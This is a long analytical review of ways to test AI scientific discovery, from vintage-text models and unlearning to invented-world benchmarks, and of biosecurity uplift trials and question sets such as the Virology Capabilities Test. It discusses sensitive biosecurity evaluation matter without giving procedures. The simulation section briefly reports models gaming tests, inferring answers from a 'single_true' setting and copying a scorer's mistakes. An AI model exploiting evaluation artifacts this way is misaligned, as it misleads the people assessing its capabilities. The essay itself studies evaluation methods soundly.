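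The science scores are a bigger problem, because GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on questions that mostly have four options. If it fails to discover quantum theory, the likely reason is that it can't do much science at all, so the failure wouldn't show whether the physics of 1899 was enough to derive the theory. Modern wording explains some of the weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in older prose, GPT-1900 rose from 32% to 36%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54% but stayed well ahead.

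So far Talkie has shown only faint signs of invention. The team gave it a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. The best one reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but coming up with the ideas in Turing's paper would be far harder.

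Larger vintage models will do better, but the supply of old text is limited. The Talkie team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far less capable than current models. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930 and found a similar limit. Models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers were likely for the period, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers, which a rediscovery test requires.

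### Making a model forget

Unlearning further trains a capable modern model to remove particular knowledge, usually for privacy, copyright or safety. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed using it to test whether a model can make discoveries. The tester would choose a result, such as a theorem, and remove it along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, intermediate results leading to it, and indirect ways the model could reconstruct it. The tester would then look for remaining traces, give the model basic axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker or hidden tests would check the answer.

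It is hard to decide how much related material to remove along with the theory. If the tester removes too little, the model can recall the answer from what is left, but removing everything that leads to the result leaves the model nothing to derive it from. Mathematicians can identify the earlier results a proof depends on, but for a theory like natural selection it would be very hard to decide what to remove.

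Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a test of this kind on 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they rewarded a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, until it no longer described the algorithm when asked. This is narrower than Yang's closure because they targeted only questions about the algorithm itself, not everything that leads to it.

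The model then got a programming problem that it could solve in time only with the forgotten algorithm or an equally fast one. It could run code, and after each failure another copy of the model criticized its work. The researchers ran 128 attempts for each algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the number of algorithms the model recovered at least once.

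| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Nine of the algorithms were not recovered by any model without a hint. One of these was the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for searching text, which Yang had suggested as a first trial. The models mostly recovered algorithms with a simple structure or central idea.

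Comparing the three levels of help shows how much the models contributed themselves. Gemma never recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices when given no hint or only a general one, but it succeeded in 88% of attempts when given step-by-step instructions. It could turn a description of the method into working code, but it didn't find the method on its own. If researchers had used only the detailed prompt, they could easily have reported this as a rediscovery.

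Even in the version without hints, the prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm specified how fast the solution had to be. This implied that an algorithm of that speed existed, an assurance the original inventors did not have.

Unlearning also tends to be incomplete. A model may stop mentioning an algorithm but retain the knowledge, and a little more training or a different prompt can bring it back. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent. This is reasonable, but unlearning can also damage related skills, which would lower the rates. The researchers tried to avoid this by keeping the programming problems out of the unlearning data. The models' success with detailed hints suggests that their coding skills survived, but doesn't show whether their ability to come up with ideas did. The models are also small, so the results are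 weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The researchers also prevented models from writing words associated with the algorithm's name, without any unlearning. Success rates still fell by 19% to 39%, which the researchers take as evidence that the models rely heavily on memory. That may be right, but banning words could also disrupt a model's reasoning in other ways.

### Disguising the problem

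A tester can also leave the model's knowledge intact and try to stop the model from recognising the problem. The first version of the AInstein test presented landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their fields.

Removing names doesn't always hide a famous theory. In the renaming experiment described earlier, a model still recognised relativity every time. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* explains that the model could identify the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) whatever the symbols were called. This factor appears throughout special relativity, and removing it would change the physics.

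The full version of the test avoids famous discoveries. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One AI model read each paper's abstract and described the problem without the solution. A second model proposed a solution without seeing the paper, and revised it until two AI critics accepted it. Another model judged whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

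The best system solved more than 70% of the problems but matched the published method at most 19% of the time. In one success, two models independently found the central idea of a paper on artificial memory, storing related items in a curved space that suits hierarchies. In one failure, the published method sped up AI agents with a technique from computer processors, which predict the next step and start on it early. The models instead suggested storing old results and using faster software. They generally did well when the method was already familiar in the field and badly when it came from another field.

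Mishra and colleagues argue that high success combined with little rediscovery is evidence of real problem-solving. This pattern does suggest that the models weren't simply reciting the papers, but they could have recalled other standard methods instead. Nobody implemented the proposals, so "solved" means only that an AI judge found them convincing. Some of the papers may also have been public before the models' training ended.

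A smaller study dealt with the last problem by using papers submitted to the 2026 conference, after the models' cut-offs. Twenty researchers compared AI proposals with the published solutions without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged the AI proposal the better solution to the stated problem 74% of the time. But they often disagreed with one another, and one of the models had written the problem statements, which may have favoured the kind of solutions that models propose. The 19% is the relevant figure for a reproduction test, since the target is a particular method and not just any good idea.

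### Starting from raw data

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha used a table of numbers to try to hide Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Kepler made the discovery early in the 17th century, mainly by analysing the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. Panchekha thought it was a good target because the data already existed and most of the work was analysis.

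He simulated two planets with orbits similar to those of Earth and Mars. He avoided their exact orbits because a model might recognise the length of a Martian year. He then calculated where the sun, the Mars-like planet and a pole star would appear in the sky over 30 years. This gave him about 15,000 observations, roughly ten times as precise as Brahe's. He removed the labels, gave the table to ChatGPT Pro and said the data came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment.

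The model worked for 67 minutes. It plotted the data, looked for repeating cycles and fitted the readings with more and more circular motions, much as ancient astronomers did. It once tried adding two circular motions, which is equivalent to both planets circling the sun, as Copernicus proposed. But it never tried ellipses for the planets, and its final report hardly mentioned Mars. When Panchekha gave it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking that answer and concluded that the data supported it, but still couldn't recover the exact geometry.

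Panchekha concluded that the model had reached Copernicus's theory but not Kepler's. This was one attempt by one model from the GPT-5 era, so it is weak evidence of what AI systems can do now. Unlike Kepler, the model was promised that a simple law existed, that somebody had recently found it and that it was "almost geometrical". But the prompt hid two facts that Kepler knew, that the objects were planets and that the numbers were directions in the sky. Panchekha acknowledged that hiding that the measurements were spherical may have made the task too hard.

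He could find out how much each detail mattered by changing one at a time and comparing success rates over many attempts. The success rate without any hints would be a better measure of the model's own contribution.

Some tests use invented laws so that models can't answer from memory. *NewtonBench* (2025) does this with a set of physics tasks. *Unsatz* (2026) has 80 simulated worlds in 20 subject areas. In each world, an AI agent has to choose its own experiments and write a program that predicts new results, without being told what form the equations take. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models each solved between 17 and 24.

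*Unsatz* also checks why agents failed. The researchers took the correct equations and set the numerical constants using only the data that the failed agent had collected. In 268 of 490 failures, the resulting program passed the hidden tests, so the agent had enough data but hadn't found the right equations. Similarly, ChatGPT Pro had plenty of good data but kept adjusting its circles.

An invented world provides a much cleaner test than a historical one of whether an agent can find an unknown law, and the best current models can often find one. But because an invented world has no history, it can't show whether the knowledge available in 1904 was enough to develop relativity.

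### Hindsight in the sources

Someone who knows the answer usually chooses the evidence, which can make the answer much easier to find. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that isn't a language model and starts with no knowledge of physics. From 46 experiments in mechanics, it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. This is impressive, but people selected the experiments knowing which laws they illustrate, whereas early physicists had to work out which of the many things they could measure were worth measuring.

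*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* proposes having an AI agent discover the heliocentric model, a test that has a milder version of this problem. The agent can use a software library to look up the position of any observable celestial object at any moment. The library calculates these positions using modern astronomy, so the agent gets a complete, clean record that no ancient observer had.

Collections of old text are selective too. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training data, while scientific papers from the Royal Society make up about 0.1%. Libraries are more likely to keep and scan books that later generations valued, so successful ideas are probably overrepresented. Training on only one language can instead underrepresent them. Einstein published his early work in German, so a model trained only on English might miss the papers he built on.

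Old texts also leave out what scientists knew but didn't write down. A physicist in 1904 could ask colleagues which experiments they trusted, as the Glasgow team did with the Moscow measurements of sapphire. A vintage model may therefore fail even if the knowledge of the time was sufficient for people who had all of it.

### Luck

One success proves less than it seems to, especially if the tester allows many attempts. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of finding an algorithm on each attempt. Over 128 independent attempts, its chance of finding it at least once is

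1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

The success rates in the unlearning study are more informative than the number of algorithms that a model recovered at least once. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, gets credit for one algorithm that it found in only one of 128 attempts.

Picking out successes afterwards can make lucky guesses look like rediscovery. A model that writes hundreds of speculations about light and gravity will probably produce a few that resemble Einstein's ideas. The tester should therefore set the number of attempts and the standard for success beforehand, and check whether the model also proposes theories that turned out to be wrong. A model that suggests both relativity and its failed rivals may have guessed widely without being able to tell which was right.

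Failures can also be a matter of luck. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations of general relativity but rejected them because of a mistake about weak gravitational fields. Einstein took two more years to return to them, so he would have failed the Einstein Test if it had ended in 1914.

### Can a language model form new axioms?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that current language models would fail Hassabis's test no matter how well it was designed. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds general patterns in data, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models can't do abduction in the way that new physics requires.

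Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Einstein could not have deduced its basic principles, because deductions start from principles. He could not have found them as patterns in data either, because the only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof and realised that the person would feel no gravity. Zahavy calls this a jump from physical experience to a new axiom. He believes that a system trained on text has no physical experience to start from, and would need a simulated world to act in.

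The historical part of the argument shows convincingly that fitting data better would not have led to general relativity. The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is much weaker. People have written a great deal about falling, lifts and weightlessness, and Zahavy doesn't show that a model can't reason from these descriptions. Part of his evidence, that language models had trouble with basic arithmetic in 2024, is long out of date.

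AI systems have also produced new mathematics. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous proofs of open questions among AI's achievements. These proofs show that models can do more than repeat what they have read, but they don't refute Zahavy, who accepts that AI is getting very good at deduction. A long proof may need new concepts, so the line between deduction and invention is less sharp than he suggests, but mathematicians had already stated these questions and agreed on the axioms. He also limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences.

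The *Unsatz* results are closer to what he has in mind, because the agents had to find rules that nobody had given them. But they were looking for the equations of a particular system, and the test rewarded accurate predictions, whereas Einstein had very little error to correct. Shalyt and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI discoveries of the first two kinds, but put only a question mark under the third. They think AI systems mainly lack the ability to ask the right question or propose the right principle. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) is more hopeful that researchers can describe concept formation in physics with formal rules that a machine might eventually follow.

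A version of Hassabis's test could help settle the disagreement. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. So a tester could train a vintage model on text from before 1907, when Einstein first had the idea about gravity and acceleration, and give the model that idea in half of the attempts. If the model succeeded only with the idea, that would support Zahavy. If it also succeeded without the idea, and the tester could rule out leakage, he would be wrong. If it failed in both conditions, as any vintage model available today almost certainly would, the test would not show whether a model could come up with the idea on its own.

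## Laboratory trials with novices and AI assistance

A language model that worked out general relativity could write down the whole theory, but the goal in a biology laboratory is usually a physical product, such as a dish of healthy cells, and the model can only advise the person making it. By 2025, AI models were outscoring most virologists on written questions about failed experiments, according to METR (2026). It was much less clear whether they could help a beginner do experiments, which mattered to people who feared that AI would make biological weapons easier to produce.

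### Hands, eyes and judgement

Beginners lack several skills needed to follow a written procedure. They may not be practised enough to measure a tiny volume of liquid or keep a sample free of contamination, and may not be able to tell by looking whether cells are healthy. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, emphasises this kind of muscle memory and sense memory, which scientists usually acquire from mentors. Beginners also have to work out why an experiment failed, a skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

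An AI adviser receives only what the novice types or photographs. The novice can easily leave out an important detail, as even the physicists who measured sapphire sometimes did when communicating with one another. In a written test, by contrast, an expert has already chosen the relevant details and put them into technical language for the model.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest public test of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone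 and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Participants worked alone on five tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used unrelated, low-risk materials for each task, so completing them all would not produce anything dangerous.

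Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but the staff trained them only in safety and didn't explain the equipment. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but could not study for the tasks at home.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and read discussion forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search results. It also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could consult an expert. Four people in the group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

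The AI models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous questions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so a difference in training could not explain a difference in results.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the groups together. This precaution mattered because Active Site lowered the standard for virus production after the trial, to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials provided. It would have been better to test what staff could achieve beforehand, but Active Site made the change before anyone analysing the results knew which group was which, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group deliberately.

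### Success rates

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

The rates for individual tasks come from the paper and from a summary by Active Site.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
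| Micropipetting (measuring very small volumes) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences in the four main tasks was statistically significant, though cell culture came close. If AI made no difference to cell culture, a lead at least this large for the AI group would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference. This result is less reliable because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike. Active Site also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. Still, the models probably did help with cell culture, since the AI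 group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

The AI group's lead in virus production is harder to interpret. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try it, and more people in the AI group qualified, which may explain some of the lead.

Active Site also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. At every step except the last one in molecular cloning, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI. The step results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had usually completed the earlier ones. An analysis of how far participants got on each task estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

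Finally, Active Site pooled the results from all five tasks to estimate the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate with AI would be about 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% would be plausible. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing the data, so it is exploratory. It suggests that these models probably helped novices somewhat and were unlikely to have tripled their success rate.

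### What the internet group showed

The internet group also tested whether public information was enough without instruction. More than half of its members succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or an AI model, and five completed the whole core sequence. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because a mentor normally teaches scientists sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells.

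The TEA laser builders, who had articles but no working laser to look at, did much worse. One reason may be that the public record now includes a great deal of video. The cell culture result supports Revill and Jefferson's argument, in a paper on tacit knowledge and biological weapons, that information technology was partly eroding the barrier that such knowledge creates. But it does not show that mentors are unnecessary in general, because most people in both groups failed at every task except micropipetting and cell culture.

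### What participants found useful

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day but still watched a lot of videos. A video can show how hard to press something or what a healthy sample looks like, which is difficult to put into words. Participants rated each AI model separately, so YouTube may not have been more helpful than all the models together.

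Over the course of the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work alone probably doesn't explain why the AI users lost confidence in it. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

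Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A photograph could have shown details that a beginner would not know how to describe. But participants who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Heavier use may still have helped, since the estimates are imprecise and struggling participants may have asked for more help.

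### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

According to the trial's records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for the molecular cloning task and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. This at first suggested that most of them knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) came to a different conclusion after researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method, which left 29 people with a workable plan. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% by the original count.

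People can choose the pieces at a computer, so manual skill explains fewer of the failures than the original records implied. Still, 17 people with a workable plan failed. With a good plan, the other participants might have succeeded less than 41% of the time, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The models often gave incorrect advice in the conversations. The internet group, which had no AI advice, did slightly better at cloning, so the models' mistakes may have cancelled out whatever help they gave.

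The clearest benefit of AI in this trial was in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill and observation, although one might expect AI to help most with planning. Many people failed at cloning because of a choice that required no manual skill or observation. The models could give good step-by-step instructions for a common procedure, and enough of the participants could follow them. The models were much less reliable at analysing particular DNA sequences.

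### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. The task took about three days, and each person could try it twice. A technician had already checked that the task could be done with the materials provided.

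Three of the five people in the AI group completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people in the AI group and two in the internet group had made proinsulin. The final difference was one person, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift.

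The staff also helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt, and gave them brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers see more of the procedure, but participants in both groups sometimes had an expert's help as well as the internet. The researchers therefore can't tell from the results how often people would have succeeded without that help.

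The pilot was more informative about how advice goes wrong. While planning it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech. Volunteers found it distracting, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An experienced scientist would have recognised the mistake immediately, but a novice might spend a long time looking for the button. ChatGPT o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

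Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on observations like these rather than on statistical significance. Such observations explain failures that a success rate would hide, and the later work on the Active Site notebooks shows how valuable they can be. But someone deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release also needs to know roughly how much it helps, and ten people are far too few to show that.

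They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the comparison group can complete, because a group that already succeeds leaves little room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows the risk of following this advice too closely. Its core sequence was so difficult that hardly anyone in either group completed it. The researchers' other suggestion partly avoids this problem by dividing a procedure into stages and letting everyone attempt each stage, including those who failed the previous one.

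### Other evidence and newer models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* says that other public hands-on studies are rare, and that they were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. Besides the Los Alamos pilot, it cites work by Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute.

The UK AI Security Institute is more optimistic about what novices can do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". (A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle chemicals or biological samples.) This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Active Site result, since some novices succeeded there with AI and some without it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it hoped to publish more of its research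 on laboratory tasks later.

The same report found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. The institute tested selected procedures in a laboratory to check its scoring. But the report compared the two groups' written procedures, so it doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried them out.

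No public hands-on trial appears to have tested models released in 2026, so the evidence still rests on models from mid-2025 or earlier, which are now far behind the best available. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work. They found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes in the Active Site conversations and handled badly written prompts better. A new trial could well find more uplift, at least in molecular cloning. However, better advice may not help as much at the bench, and measuring its effect there would require another trial.

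One reason for the delay is that these trials are slow. The Active Site study took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's article for METR. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, and four major new models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models at once, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Most of the cost is in setting up the trial and recruiting people, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

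This schedule would work only if companies could correct a mistake. If a later trial shows that a model is dangerous, a company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

### How far the results generalise

In the trial, Active Site provided the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and let novices do the tasks separately. Novices working elsewhere would have to set up a laboratory, obtain everything and get each stage to work with the next, so they would probably succeed less often, with or without AI. AI could help them more or less than it helped the trial's participants. It might be particularly useful for planning and purchasing, which the trial left out.

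Most participants were students with some background in science, which may have helped them understand the videos and the models. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, but may still have been less determined than someone pursuing their own goal.

Eight weeks may have been too short for these participants. If AI mainly helps people get started, a longer trial could turn the AI group's lead at intermediate steps into more completed tasks. But the internet group could instead catch up.

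The ban on outside help was necessary to measure what AI contributed, but people outside a trial can ask a friend or join a group with an experienced member. Such contact seemed to determine whether attempts to build the TEA laser succeeded. An expert might make AI less necessary, or might make it much more useful by spotting its mistakes and asking better questions. Neither the Active Site trial nor the Los Alamos pilot can show which, because all their participants were novices. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

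The results of both trials depended on what information the models could provide and how well participants could get it out of them. A four-hour course was not much preparation, and more experienced users might have got better results from the same models. The Active Site researchers suggest giving participants more training. A new trial could give some participants the short course and others several weeks of practice at questioning the models. If the second group did much better, the 2025 results probably underestimated how much the models could help a skilled user.

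## Using questions, plans and partial tasks instead

Trials like Active Site's are too slow to repeat for every new model, so developers mostly rely on proxies, such as question sets and written plans. Proxies also avoid the danger of producing the technology itself. The Livermore physicists, for example, stopped at a design on paper.

Using a question set instead of a trial doesn't always save money. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known set of questions, cost about $0.4 million, LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology tasks, cost $2.9 million, and the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. A finished question set costs little to reuse, but models tend to outperform experts on it within months, and developers can then no longer use it to show that a model performs worse than experts.

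### Tests of workplace judgement

Psychologists gave people written tests of tacit knowledge long before anyone gave such tests to AI models. In the 1980s, Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner tried to measure what people learn at work without being taught. They called this tacit knowledge, although an experienced colleague could put much of it into words, and they saw it as part of a "practical intelligence" separate from academic intelligence.

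Their inventories briefly describe situations at work and list possible responses to each. The person taking the test rates how good each response is, and the researchers compare the ratings with the average ratings of a group of experts. Suppose experts give three ways of handling a difficult employee average ratings of 8, 3 and 5 out of 9. Someone who rates them 7, 6 and 5 is off by 1, 3 and 0. One common method adds the squares of these differences, so the score is 1 + 9 + 0 = 10, and lower is better. But a person who knew nothing about management and rated everything 5 would score 9 + 4 + 0 = 13, which is nearly as good. People also get better scores for agreeing with the experts even where the experts are wrong.

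RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests, describes a 1985 study in which Wagner and Sternberg found that scores correlated with several measures of career success in three samples of people in business or academic psychology. Sternberg and his colleagues generally reported correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5 with measures such as salary and performance ratings. A correlation of 0.3 means the scores account for only 9% of the variation in performance, so an employer would learn something about a large group of applicants but little about any one of them.

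Critics mostly accepted that the scores predicted something but disputed what they measured. To show that tacit knowledge was separate from general intelligence, Wagner and Sternberg gave two groups of students at elite colleges a verbal intelligence test and found no correlation with their tacit knowledge scores. RIOT IQ objects that these students were not yet working in the fields concerned and differed too little in intelligence for a correlation to show up clearly. The company has an interest in the answer, but the statistical problem is real. Barrett (2003) complained that Sternberg often supported the idea with a study of workers in a milk-processing plant, a very specific group. Gottfredson (2003) made the most detailed attack in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, arguing that a few small studies in five occupations could not establish a new general ability, whatever they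 found. Perhaps people with high scores knew more about their jobs, and intelligent people had learned more from the same experience.

The critics have the stronger case about whether practical intelligence is a separate ability. Their objection also applies to AI tests, because a proxy can predict success without measuring the ability it is named after. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, members of the internet group who did better on a nonverbal reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the test contained no biology.

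### Single steps, simulations and written plans

The closest proxy for the full task is doing part of it, such as measuring small volumes of liquid. Most participants in the Active Site trial managed this, but very few completed the core tasks. Small risks of error add up over a long procedure. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each of ten independent steps right has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

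It is also hard to know how well someone needs to do a single step. Active Site at first required participants to pass the measuring task before continuing. So few passed that it added an easier standard on the second day, and from day 10 it let participants continue even if they had not met the easier standard.

Simulated tasks keep the planning and analysis but leave out the physical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, includes results from ReproBAIT, in which agents rebuild AI tools for biology. Because these tools are software, the simulation leaves out very little. A version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

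Simulations can have flaws that laboratory experiments can't. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't told that exactly one would, but some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a computer setting whose name included "single_true". In another test, a prediction program scored the model's DNA designs. OpenAI is retiring that test partly because a model could score well by copying the program's mistakes.

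Written plans are a less direct test, because a grader has to predict what would happen if someone followed them. A grader might well have approved the TEA laser's circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show where to put the capacitor.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial where biologists wrote virology procedures. According to an online summary, *RSP Evaluations*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When scoring gives partial credit, a procedure can score fairly well even if it wouldn't work.

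Expert graders may also mark down a plan that would work but isn't how they would do it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models reason about and modify laboratory procedures, found that models were relatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse at guessing which approach an expert would consider best or most likely.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

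Troubleshooting questions don't require a plan either, only a diagnosis of what went wrong in an experiment someone else has described. The best known are in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the test's developers wanted questions about the practical knowledge that virologists exchange in meetings and corridors.

The developers recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience, and 68 of them together contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The developers then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with material they considered too hazardous. The final set had 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

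In the usual format, a question comes with four to ten statements, and the answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, which sounds terrible. But suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only 24% of the time:

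0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

Someone who judged 90% of the statements correctly would score 59%. The format therefore turns a moderate difference in knowledge into a very large difference in scores.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on matched questions. By September 2026 Astra had reached 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although this score excludes questions the model refused to answer.

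SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents a consensus among several virologists, and that models trained on the writing of a whole field are good at finding the consensus. That is plausible, but it also means that VCT rewards agreement with experts, a weakness it shares with Sternberg and Wagner's inventories. Specialists agreed with the official answer on only about a fifth of the questions in their own field, so some of the official answers may be wrong or debatable. SecureBio has itself found cases where models consistently disagree with the answer key. The virologists also had to work without the colleagues they would normally ask.

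### Tacit knowledge questions in system cards

OpenAI uses VCT and three other question sets to help decide whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company suspects that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices. The table shows Astra's results from September 2026.

| Test | Format | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct |
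|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions, select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions with four choices | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The 60 multiple-choice questions come closest to testing tacit knowledge explicitly. OpenAI wrote them with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. Some can be answered only by someone who knows people in the field or has tracked down a paper's authors, and others only by someone who has tried the procedure. The threshold is based on the experts' most common answer to each question. For the other three tests, the threshold is roughly the score that one expert in five would beat.

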